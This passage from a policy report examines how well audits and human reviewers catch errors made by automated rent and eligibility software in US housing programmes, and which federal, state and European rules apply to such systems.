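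Running the same file again doesn't enlarge the sample, so running 25 files 12 times each still gives a sample of 25 files. When Simpson and colleagues gave a model seven cases ten times each and got no correct answers, they could conclude that its success rate on those seven was at most 4.19%. That limit applies to repeated attempts at the same cases, not to new ones.

### Flagged and unflagged files need separate samples

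Consider again the authority with 5,000 voucher households, whose software flags 90 of them correctly and 245 wrongly. It also misses ten violations.

| | Households | Wrong results | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 335 | 245 | 73% |
| Not flagged | 4,665 | 10 | 0.2% |
| All | 5,000 | 255 | 5.1% |

A random sample of 300 from all households would contain about 20 flagged files. The auditor would probably report that the software is right about 95% of the time, although nearly three quarters of its flags are mistakes. Sampling only flagged files would reveal the mistaken flags, but not the violations that the software failed to flag.

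An auditor might instead check 100 flagged and 300 unflagged files. The flagged sample would estimate the share of wrongful flags to within about ten percentage points of the true 73%. The unflagged sample is less informative. About half the time, it would contain none of the ten missed violations. Even if all 300 files were correct, up to 1% of unflagged households, or about 47, could still be in violation, in which case the software would be missing a third of all violations. For a closer estimate, auditors can check a larger sample of unflagged files or pick out the riskiest ones, such as households whose wages have changed a lot.

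To get an overall error rate, the auditor must weight each sample by the size of its group. Suppose 73 of the 100 flagged files in the sample are wrong and all 300 unflagged ones are right. Combining the samples without weighting gives 73 errors in 400 files, or 18%. With weighting, the 73% rate applies only to the 335 flagged households, which gives about 245 errors among all 5,000 households, or 4.9%.

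### Errors that affect only a few households

Suppose the software makes only one mistake, counting all the earnings of adult full-time students. At this authority, 20 households have such a student with a job, and all of them pay too much. The overall error rate is 0.4%, so the software would meet a 1% standard. A random sample of 300 households has a 29% chance of including none of the 20, and a sample of 25 has a 90% chance.

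Bae had this problem with the data for the Korean study. An audit found that about 2% of the labels recording each firm's status were wrong. Correcting them and filling some gaps only changed the overall agreement from 89.2% to 89.1%. But the errors were concentrated among the few firms that could help decide between two readings of a disputed provision. Before the correction, these firms were split fairly evenly between the two readings. Afterwards, 130 of 189 yearly records supported one of them.

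If the log records which rules the software applied to each household, an auditor can sample by rule, pulling a few files for each one, including rare ones such as the student exclusion or prorated aid. One or two files per rule may be enough to expose a mistake in a rule engine, but language models are less consistent, so auditors need to check more files.

### Legal correctness and unequal outcomes

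An audit of legal correctness checks each decision against the rule and the facts, while a disparity audit compares results between groups, such as women and men or different ethnic groups. A system can pass one of these audits and fail the other.

Suppose an authority gives priority on its waiting list to people who already live in the town. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B. The software checks every address correctly and gives priority to the 300 residents in group A and the 80 in group B. A correctness audit would find no errors, but half of group A gets priority, compared with a fifth of group B. Because the difference comes from the policy, any remedy would require changing the policy. Fair housing law determines whether the difference is unlawful.

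In another town, the software misreads payslips and refuses 30 of 300 eligible families in group A and 20 of 200 in group B. The rate of wrongful refusals is 10% in both groups, so a disparity audit finds no difference between them, even though the authority has wrongly refused 50 families.

Errors can also fall mainly on one group while remaining rare overall. Suppose a database match wrongly flags 40 of 5,000 tenants, a rate of 0.8%. If the usual cause is a surname changed on marriage, nearly all 40 may be women. To detect this, an auditor has to compare error rates by group, with a large enough sample from each. Showing that the rate is below 1% in each of four groups takes about 1,200 error-free files, instead of the 300 needed to show it for tenants overall. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla propose group comparisons as a separate layer in addition to their legal check, because a solver that examines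 one explanation at a time cannot find patterns across applicants.

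## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

When a program passes a doubtful case to a person, that person also makes mistakes. In a recent federal test, auditors judged about a quarter of voucher payments improper, typically because staff had used a wrong figure or skipped a required step. In experiments, people who review a computer's advice catch only some of its errors and reject a good deal of correct advice.

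### How often staff err without AI

HUD has not estimated its improper voucher payments since it ended a contractor's work in 2017, and its Office of Inspector General (HUD OIG, 2025) found that it was still breaking the law on such estimates in 2024. The inspector general's auditors then made their own estimate, described in Bureaucracy Times' *The $1.4 Billion HUD Couldn't Be Bothered to Count* (2026). They checked a sample of 300 of the 2.3 million payments made in March 2025 against the documents for each. They found that 74, or 25%, were improper, and conservatively projected $1.43 billion a year in improper payments across the programme.

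That is less than 4% of the $38.4 billion the programme paid out, so most of the errors were probably small. If an authority had skipped an annual review, a rent comparison or an immigration check, nobody could show that the payment was correct, so the auditors counted all of it as improper even though the amount may have been right. The auditors drew the sample from separate groups of payments, so the share among all payments could differ somewhat from 25%.

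Income errors were the largest category. Staff had entered figures that didn't match the payslips, used old documents or skipped the comparison with EIV. Utility allowance errors came next. Staff had used the wrong schedule or apartment size. A rule engine could prevent most of the allowance errors, because the right figure comes from a table, but it would still miscalculate income from an outdated payslip. Checking EIV doesn't catch every error either, because EIV contains no pensions or state benefits. HUD agreed to work on simpler calculations and better monitoring, but it disputed parts of the audit.

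Ordinary annual audits find similar problems on a smaller scale. Organisations that spend large federal grants must have one, and the Federal Audit Clearinghouse collects the results. ProcurementExpress' *Finding 1151453 (2024-001)* (2025) describes an authority that spent $3.49 million on vouchers, enough for roughly 240 households at the national average cost. The auditors checked 25 files and found problems in seven: four late annual reviews, two income errors and one home that nobody had inspected since 2020. The income errors came from manual arithmetic and a missed student exemption, probably similar to the one for the 18-year-old daughter's wages.

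Seven in 25 is 28%, but with so few files the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 49%. ProcurementExpress' *Finding 575243 (2024-001)* reports that auditors tested 41 files at an authority with about 43,000 voucher tenants. Six had late reviews, one had the wrong income and one had the wrong payment standard, which limits the subsidy. The auditors called the sample statistically valid, but they had chosen the files "haphazardly" rather than randomly, so there is no basis for calculating a margin of error. In Washington, auditors did not receive a household form for 4 of the 60 beneficiaries they selected (ProcurementExpress' *Audit 360910*).

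In the samples of 25 and 41 files, at most two files in each sample (8% and 5%) had an error in the calculation itself. The other files with errors were late, incomplete or uninspected. Vendor software that calculates 95% of rents correctly may therefore be no better than the staff it would replace, even though the federal audit seems to put staff accuracy at 75%. A fair comparison would apply the same definition of an error to both.

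### What auditors found in three cities

*Interim Results on PHA Crime Prevention and Tenant Eligibility Determinations* (Harrison, 2026), a May memorandum from the acting inspector general, describes how the housing authorities in Washington, Chicago and Los Angeles screen tenants but does not yet give error counts. The same applicant could get different results in different cities, because Los Angeles searches five years of criminal records for a voucher applicant while Chicago, under Illinois rules, searches 180 days. In Washington, public housing staff stopped using SAVE for a time because the employees with access had retired, and HUD did not find out until a review in December 2025.

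HUD questioned the recommendation to repeat criminal checks at later reviews because it saw no "substantive evidentiary support" for it. HUD also pointed out a mistake in the auditors' draft, which would have made authorities use the EIV-SAVE report when admitting tenants, even though that report lists only people who already receive aid. Harrison softened the recommendation, but the published version still refers to admission.

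The final audits came out on September 29. They dealt largely with a mandatory rule that bars an authority from admitting anyone who must register as a sex offender for life. The table combines figures from Bureaucracy Times' *HUD Audits Find Millions in Improper Housing Payments* (2026) and *HUD Arrested 491 Fugitives in Subsidized Housing* (2026).

| Authority | Lifetime registrants wrongly admitted | Other findings |
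|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 15, who received at least $770,701 in aid | 18 tenants whose registration status at admission the authority could not verify |
| Chicago | 5 | No required later background check for 14 of 59 household members |
| Washington | 13, who received more than $1.6 million | 13 participants with an ineligible immigration status ($869,877 in aid) and 178 whose status the authority could not verify |

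The Washington registrants received about $123,000 each. At the national average of $1,200 a month, that is more than eight years of aid, so staff probably reviewed the same households several times without noticing. Federal rules do not require authorities to repeat the admission check at those reviews. The 15 cases in Los Angeles were among more than 98,000 tenants, or about one in 6,500. The auditors looked for particular violations, so none of these figures is an overall error rate.

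The Los Angeles authority disputed significant parts of the audit. The auditors had used the FBI's National Sex Offender Registry, while housing authorities rely on public registries and other screening services that may not show the same records. Some of the 15 may therefore have passed a check that staff did properly. Harrison had suggested in May that HUD consider comparing its tenant records with national registry data, which would make more sense than asking local staff to find records they can't see.

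Staff can also leave a flag unresolved. In an undated audit of EIV's report on tenants who may be receiving two subsidies, HUD OIG estimated that 3,636 flags had gone unresolved for too long, at a cost of about $340,679. That is an average of about $94 per flag, which suggests that many involved little or no double payment. The auditors asked HUD to show when each flag first appeared, so that readers could tell new flags from those that had waited six months.

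### How people use automated advice

*LLMs in Social Services* reports the experiment closest to voucher work. Gosciak and colleagues gave caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid. Caseworkers without help answered 49% correctly. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set, from 53% to 100%, so the results do not depend on any particular model's accuracy.

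The best chatbots were right at least 96% of the time and raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, so the caseworkers must have rejected correct advice on at least a fifth of the questions. Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, where it cut accuracy by two thirds. A caseworker who would have got 75% of those questions right alone would get about 25% right with wrong advice.

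Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled faulty advice better than the food-aid caseworkers did. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could notice that a score did not fit the family. The food-aid caseworkers could check the chatbot's answer only against their own knowledge of the rules.

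People may trust computers no more than they trust other advisers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, although other evidence suggested that people do follow algorithms more readily. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show this bias, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had just made them more careful.

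*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is less encouraging. It tested 1,400 recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. They saw individual recommendations, which make a pattern across groups hard to notice.

Adding a person can make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when they were worse. This suggests that a housing specialist is well placed to correct a misread payslip but has little to add to a long calculation that a tested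 rule engine has already done.

A system that flags some files can make staff less careful with the others. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that asked people to think first, including one that had them decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least, so an agency that chooses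 software by staff satisfaction may pick a less effective design.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. For each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one, and repeats of the same reminder also lowered acceptance. The number of patients made no clear difference. HUD's matching report produces this kind of repeat because it keeps a corrected tenant on the list until the next refresh.

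### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a requirement for human review can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on the subject. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
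2. People cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and misjudge how accurate an algorithm is.
3. The requirement therefore gives little protection against the errors that prompted it.
4. It still makes the system look safe. Agencies can then adopt software they would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and when something goes wrong the blame falls on the front-line reviewer instead of the managers and vendors.

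Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

HUD's use of SAVE's 1% error rate is an example of the fourth premise. HUD cited the rate to support a rule that will rely heavily on automated responses, but the rate covers only cases researched by hand.

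The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Staff in Allegheny County did treat wrong scores differently from right ones, so at least some reviewers can tell them apart. Green's earlier experiments with Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict loan defaults and how defendants would behave before trial. No document in the file could have given them the answers. It is much easier to check whether a payslip reads $1,150 or $960.

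Another reply is that even poor review can be worth having. If software makes 100 errors against families and a reviewer corrects 40 of them, 40 families are better off. But this assumes that the agency would have used the software without review, and Green argues that the promise of review is often what allows the agency to use it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people in automated systems can do more than correct errors. They can also explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, or take responsibility. A tenant's right to a hearing has some of this value even when the original decision was correct. However, Green worries about reviewers who are there only to take responsibility.

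Green's argument is convincing against rules that merely call for "human review". It does not apply to review that an agency has tested and found to work, which Green's own proposal allows. The agency must then explain what its reviewers will see and how it knows they catch errors.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the screen shows the family's annual income as $53,300 and its monthly payment as $1,176, with a button marked "Approve". The arithmetic is right, but the software has mistakenly counted all of the daughter's wages, and the reviewer can discover this only by opening her school's enrolment letter. A reviewer who sees only a summary written by the same software has nothing to compare it with. Reviewers therefore need access to the original documents before anything else, and the Los Angeles audit shows that this access has to include the databases an auditor will later use.

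The letter is no use to a reviewer who doesn't know that most of a full-time student's earnings are excluded. HUD has not updated its guidebooks on rent calculation and annual reviews since 2019 and 2020, Bureaucracy Times reports, so a reviewer who looks up the rule there may find an outdated version. The software can help by showing the current text of each rule it applied.

Reviewers also need enough time to open the documents. AURA's developers budgeted 280 hours of legal review for 25 sites. HUD, by contrast, gave authorities 30 days to check its list of flagged tenants, regardless of how many names they had to check.

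The reviewer must also be free to disagree. If approving a result takes one click, while changing it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a tired reviewer will approve. An authority could require a short reason for either decision. It should also avoid judging reviewers by how many files they close, because the quickest way to close a file is to accept the software's result.

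An authority can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. A supervisor copies a finished file, changes the result so that it breaks a rule, and puts the copy in the queue. If reviewers correct 28 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, with a plausible range of 53% to 83%. The planted errors have to vary, because someone who spots every wrong sum may still overlook a missed exception. The supervisor must also withdraw the copies before the system sends any letters.

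Planting errors may keep reviewers alert as well. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a tenant's file is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 99 correct results in a row probably expects the next one to be correct too. Airport security services deal with the same problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

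Planted errors don't show how often reviewers change a correct result to a wrong one. To measure that, a second person has to reread some of the results that reviewers changed, without knowing which version came from the software.

### How many reviewers does an authority need?

The number of reviewers needed is the flags per month times the minutes per file, divided by the minutes one reviewer can spend on this work in a month.

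At the authority with 5,000 voucher households, the software flags 335. If the flags arrive evenly over a year, there are about 28 a month. If each takes 45 minutes, including a fresh database query and a note for the file, the month's flags take about 21 hours. A reviewer who has 120 hours a month after leave, meetings and training could do that in less than a fifth of their time.

If all 335 flags arrive on one list with a 30-day deadline, as HUD's did in January, reviewing them takes 251 hours and the authority needs slightly more than two full-time reviewers. With only one reviewer, each file would get about 21 minutes. Spreading the flags over several months would make careful review much easier to staff, even though the total work would be the same.

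Software also makes mistakes in files it does not flag. An authority could have people review every result, only those that go against the family, or a random sample. To compare these options, suppose the software proposes 5,000 results a year. Of these, 1,000 are adverse, such as a rent increase or a termination, and 100 of those are wrong. Another 150 are wrong among the remaining 4,000. Each review takes 30 minutes. Reviewers correct 70% of the wrong results they check, but they also change 2% of the correct results to wrong ones.

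| Results reviewed | Hours a year | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 2,500 | 175 | 95 |
| The 1,000 adverse ones | 500 | 70 | 18 |
| A random 300 | 150 | About 10 | About 6 |

Reviewing all 5,000 results leaves 170 wrong, compared with 198 if only the adverse results are reviewed. Reviewing the rest takes another 2,000 hours and reduces the total by just 28. In the process, reviewers make 77 of the 3,850 correct non-adverse results wrong, and some of those errors could raise a family's rent or end its aid.

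Whether full review reduces errors depends on how accurate the software is. The software here is wrong 5% of the time, so full review helps only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than 3.7% of the correct results. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, that limit would be 0.7%. An authority that improves its software may therefore have to train its reviewers better, or have them read fewer files, so that review does not make the results worse.

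Reviewing only adverse results misses some errors. Suppose a family's payment should fall from $1,100 to $1,039, but the software overlooks the childcare deduction and leaves it at $1,100. Because the payment hasn't changed, nobody reviews the file. The authority should count a refused or omitted deduction as adverse, though software that doesn't account for the deduction can't report omitting it. Rule violations that favour the household also go unreviewed.

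Reviewing a random sample of files protects few families directly, but it can show that the software keeps making the same mistake. If one file shows that the program counted all of a student's wages, staff can search for every household with a working student and correct the affected files together.

For most authorities, the best use of limited time is probably to review every adverse result and a random sample of the rest. With 300 files in the sample, that takes 650 hours a year, less than half of one reviewer's time. If one reviewer had to read all 5,000 files, each would get about 17 minutes.

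## Who is supposed to oversee these systems?

A housing authority remains responsible for decisions it makes with purchased software, and HUD supervises the authority. In tax-credit housing, the owner answers to the allocating agency and the IRS. Federal rules for testing AI that affects access to housing cover HUD's own systems, but local authorities make most eligibility decisions.

### From the vendor to HUD

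Suppose a vendor's update makes a program count all of a full-time student's wages. At the authority with 5,000 vouchers, 20 families each pay $137 a month too much, or $32,880 a year in total. The families have no contract with the vendor, so they dispute the rent with the authority. The authority has to correct the rent and repay them because its funding contract with HUD requires it to follow the voucher regulations. It can then try to recover its costs from the vendor, but the outcome depends on their contract, and software contracts often cap the vendor's liability.

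Federal grant rules make the authority responsible for settling disputes with its contractors and for checking that they deliver what they promised. The authority has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can insist on access to the calculation logs, advance notice of any change to the rules or the model, the right to run its own test cases, and the return of its data if it changes vendors.

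HUD's rating system for voucher programmes, the Section Eight Management Assessment Program (SEMAP), relies heavily on authorities checking themselves. Each authority samples its own files and reports, among other things, how many have the correct income and deductions. An authority with 5,000 vouchers must sample at least 45 files. It earns full marks on income if at least 90% are correct, which allows four wrong files in a sample of 45. A sample of that size would include no case of the student error about 83% of the time.

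If an authority performs badly, HUD can reduce the fees it pays the authority to run the programme. The inspector general audits both HUD and the authorities, but can only recommend changes. Under HUD OIG's *AI Compliance Plan* (2025), which covers the inspector general's own use of AI, staff make the final decisions and remain accountable for them.

HUD has fewer staff for oversight. GAO found that the department lost 29% of its staff in 2025 and made big cuts to its technology contracts, according to *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (Bracken, 2026). People who depend on HUD's technology services blamed delays on "fewer HUD staff with technical knowledge". At an early 2026 congressional hearing, Representative Al Green, a Democrat, argued that staffing cuts and chronic underfunding hinder HUD's oversight of housing authorities (NLIHC, 2026). Green is a political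 opponent of the administration, but GAO's count is consistent with his argument.

### What housing authorities have adopted

A housing authority must write its local choices into its administrative plan and keep records on each family for years. In 2026 it also had to attest that it had reviewed its list of SAVE flags. None of these duties requires it to record which decisions a machine-learning system influenced.

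Searches found no AI policy adopted by a named housing authority, though some may have unpublished policies. In Pittsburgh's pilot, a housing specialist still makes the decision, but that arrangement covers only one product.

Since March 3, 2026, mortgage companies that sell loans to Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage buyer, or service those loans have had to document their uses of AI, the risks, and the protections against those risks, according to NCSHA (2026). A housing authority that sets a voucher family's rent appears to have no equivalent federal duty.

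A local policy could start from the questions CLA suggests for managers of subsidised buildings: what data an output relied on, who reviewed it, what they concluded and where the record is. An authority could require answers to all four in the file before sending any termination letter.

### From the owner to the IRS

The law makes the owner of a tax-credit building responsible for compliance, whether the owner buys faulty screening software or misreads payslips by hand. Under Treasury regulations, an allocating agency is not liable for violations by the owners it monitors. The agency may hire a contractor to inspect buildings and read tenant files, but it cannot delegate its duty to notify the IRS.

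The process runs in this order:

1. The owner certifies to the agency every year that the building complies.
2. At least once every three years, the agency inspects the building and checks a sample of apartments and tenant files.
3. If it finds a violation, it notifies the owner in writing and sets a period for correcting it, normally up to 90 days.
4. Within 45 days after that period ends, the agency sends the IRS Form 8823, the report of noncompliance. It must do so even if the owner has fixed the problem.
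5. The IRS decides whether the owner loses credits or has to repay some.

Agencies use Form 8823 to report wrongful admissions, but usually not wrongful refusals. Suppose the software uses the voucher's adjusted income in the tax-credit test and admits the family whose annual income is $53,825. If that family's file is in the sample, the agency will probably find the error and report it. But if the software imputes too much income and refuses the family that qualifies by $175, the owner has usually broken no tax-credit rule, and there may be nothing to report. An owner worried about being reported therefore has a reason to prefer software that refuses doubtful cases.

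Reporting a violation also helps only if somebody uses the report. In 2016, GAO found that the IRS had entered into its database fewer than 2% of the violation reports it had received since 2009. The IRS has since acted on GAO's recommendations about these reports.

### The federal AI rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its current AI rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster and reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's access to housing. OMB presumes a use is high-impact if the system decides on access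 to public housing, judges whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, or detects benefit fraud.

For these uses, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before using it
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- monitor how the system performs after launch
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
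- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public comment, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model still has to test the system, for example by sending it questions and examining the answers. Any housing authority could test the system it uses in the same way, with the 18-year-old student and her $6,000 as a test case.

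Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. That officer can also waive a required practice for a particular system, in writing, if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The phrase "principal basis" matters most in practice, because an agency can argue that its software only informs a staff member who then decides. OMB anticipated part of that argument. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and an official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must record that finding in writing.

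M-25-21 does not bind local housing authorities. It never mentions them, and it applies only to departments and other establishments in the federal executive branch. The legal definition it uses expressly excludes the government of the District of Columbia and its subdivisions. The memorandum does cover AI acquired "on behalf of" a federal agency, but the argument that this includes software an authority buys with HUD's money looks weak, because the authority buys it for its own work. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a tenant could not sue HUD for skipping a test.

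Its definition of AI excludes systems that run entirely on rules defined by people, and so excludes much of the software that has harmed tenants so far.

| System | Who runs it | Do the high-impact practices apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A HUD model that scores housing authorities or grantees | HUD | Yes, if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision |
| The EIV-SAVE match | HUD and USCIS | Probably not, if the match follows fixed rules |
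| Pittsburgh's document-checking pilot | Housing authority | No |
| Software that sends a termination letter when a form is missing | Housing authority | No, because the authority is local and the rule is fixed |
| A landlord's tenant-screening score | Landlord and vendor | No, but fair housing law applies |

### How HUD applies them

HUD's chief AI officer describes the department's procedure in Sidle (2025), *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*. An office that wants a new system submits a request, and technology staff determine whether the system involves AI. If it does, the system's owner fills in a checklist about its data, its outputs and its effects on eligibility, access, benefits, rights and safety. A "yes" to any of these effects makes the use high-impact. This threshold is lower than OMB's "principal basis" test, so HUD's procedure should catch systems that only advise.

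A technical committee then decides whether to approve the system. If the committee approves it, HUD adds the system to its published inventory of AI use cases. Another review before launch is supposed to block any high-impact system that has not met the requirements.

The procedure has two weak points. First, it sends only "non-embedded" AI to the high-impact review, so a model inside a commercial product could miss that review, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually. Second, HUD's chief AI officer, who can waive the safeguards, is also its chief information officer and therefore runs the office that delivers the systems.

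According to MeriTalk, the inventory listed only four uses in October 2024, three of them at Ginnie Mae, which guarantees mortgage securities. An older copy on HUD's website describes a 2023 trial that analysed grantees' housing plans because staff lacked the capacity to study them in depth.

### HUD's tool for checking grantees' spending

In 2026, HUD prepared a much more ambitious system. The department pays grantees roughly $77 billion a year, and Irving Dennis, its acting chief financial officer, told senators in July that it did not know how grantees spent the money. Dennis wanted AI to collect the invoice or contract behind every cheque a grantee writes to a vendor. In *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, Bracken (2026) reported that HUD had tried the tool on ten grantees and planned to launch it on September 30.

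Dennis called the pilot a "great success" but gave no error rate. Even if HUD had picked the ten grantees at random and none had encountered a serious problem, up to 26% of all grantees could still encounter one. The trial could have been exempt from the minimum practices as a pilot, but a department-wide launch would not be. Software that may lead HUD to question or recover a housing provider's money affects access to government resources, which OMB lists among the high-impact effects.

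A week before the planned launch, the tool was not in HUD's inventory. A source at HUD told Bracken that the list was being updated. OMB requires an update only once a year, so the omission did not necessarily break OMB's rules. But HUD's own procedure is to add a system to the inventory when it is approved, well before launch. Either HUD had not followed its procedure or the public list was out of date, and an outsider could not tell which.

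None of the dozens of housing organisations and think tanks that Bracken contacted had heard of the tool. Sharon Cornelissen of the Consumer Federation of America saw it as part of a pattern of AI "rolling out quickly without due diligence". Other critics feared that officials could use it to target grantees for political reasons, or that small organisations would lack the resources to contest its mistakes. If a small charity writes 1,200 cheques a year and the tool wrongly questions 2% of them, staff have to answer 24 queries. At 90 minutes each, that takes 36 hours, nearly a full working week.

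HUD says its staff remain responsible for review, verification and final decisions. Dennis also promised that grantees could submit their data daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. The case for the tool is reasonable, if limited, because a department that cannot see its grantees' invoices will miss a good deal of misspending. HUD's promise about staff is harder to assess without knowing how many flags each person will have to review.

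On December 3, HUD published a privacy notice, open for comment until January 4, 2027, for the HUD Unified Grants System (HUGS), which combines grant management, a recipient portal and an analytics platform. Dennis has called HUGS the finance division's main AI effort, and the spending tool appears to belong to it. The system will also use Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks recipients' identity and eligibility before an agency sends money (Bracken, 2026, *HUD seeks comments on AI and analytics system to manage grants*). Database matching would thus be part of overseeing grantees as well as tenants.

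Bracken's December article does not report whether the spending tool started on September 30. If it did, HUD used it for two months before inviting comments on the wider system. A privacy notice covers what records HUD keeps and who may see them. It cannot replace the impact assessment, which would have to cover how often the tool is wrong.

### A screening score in court

Private companies also make software that determines whether people can use their housing vouchers. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a voucher and good references from earlier landlords, applied for an apartment in 2021. SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score below the landlord's minimum. The management company rejected her application and told her that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

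Louis and another tenant sued SafeRent and the management company in 2022. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, they argued that the score was based on credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, and did not account for the voucher. If rent is $1,685 a month and the housing authority pays $1,200 of it directly to the landlord regardless of the tenant's credit record, she owes $485, so a score based on the full rent overstates the risk. Because Black and Hispanic renters tend to have lower credit scores and are more likely to hold vouchers, the plaintiffs claimed that the score had a discriminatory effect under the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law.

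Landlords have an interest in knowing whether a tenant will pay even $485, and HUD (2024) called that interest legitimate in its guidance on tenant screening. The dispute was over whether SafeRent's score predicted whether a tenant would pay. SafeRent also argued that fair housing law did not apply to it because landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the main fair housing claims against the company proceed.

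The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years, nationwide, it would not score applicants who use vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the score. A settlement creates no precedent, so another court could still accept the company's argument. But the case shows that a vendor can face a claim directly, even when a customer makes the final decision.

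### Which fair housing rules still stand

According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024), landlords who hire a screening company remain responsible for their own decisions and may be liable for the company's conduct. Under the same HUD guidance, the company must also avoid discriminatory AI.

It is unclear whether HUD still stands by its tenant-screening guidance. In April 2026, HUD published a notice, reproduced by govinfo, listing eight fair housing documents it had withdrawn. One was guidance on AI in housing advertisements, issued on the same day in 2024 as the screening guidance. The screening guidance is not on that list, nor among the 13 further documents in Williams (2026), *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*. HUD could still have withdrawn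 it without announcing this yet, since both sets of withdrawals took effect in September 2025, months before HUD announced them. The department is also still reviewing its remaining guidance. A landlord would be unwise to rely on the screening guidance, or to assume that the duties it describes have ended, since those duties come from the Fair Housing Act.

HUD is also retreating from "disparate impact", the legal theory behind the SafeRent case. The theory covers policies that harm a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations. In August, HUD (2026) proposed to drop similar provisions for organisations that receive its money, which would include housing authorities. The second proposal had a 60-day comment period, and it is unclear whether HUD has finalised either change.

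Removing the regulations would not repeal the Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, the change would leave interpretation entirely to the courts and make such cases harder to bring. Ramzey Smith (2026) of the National Fair Housing Alliance reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing civil rights law in housing and other fields. A tenant's prospects may therefore depend increasingly on the state they live in.

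### State and European law

State laws on automated decisions fill some of the gaps, unevenly:

- In Texas, since January 2026, government bodies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A housing authority's chatbot would probably need such a notice, but a program that silently miscalculates a rent would not.
- In Connecticut, state agencies have had to assess AI systems before deploying them since 2024. That law does not reach local authorities.
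- In California, privacy regulations give people the right to notice, and in many cases to opt out, when a business uses automated technology for significant decisions, including those on housing. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules could cover a large landlord, but not a public authority.
- Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on "consequential decisions", with housing among them. It delayed the law before it took effect and has kept debating changes, so landlords and vendors there need to check the current text.

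The federal government may override some of these laws. In March 2026 the White House published an outline for AI legislation, which NCSHA describes as the latest step in the White House's effort to limit states' power to set AI rules. Some Republican governors and legislators have resisted that effort.

The European Union classes AI as high-risk when public bodies use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, but it has postponed the resulting duties to December 2, 2027.
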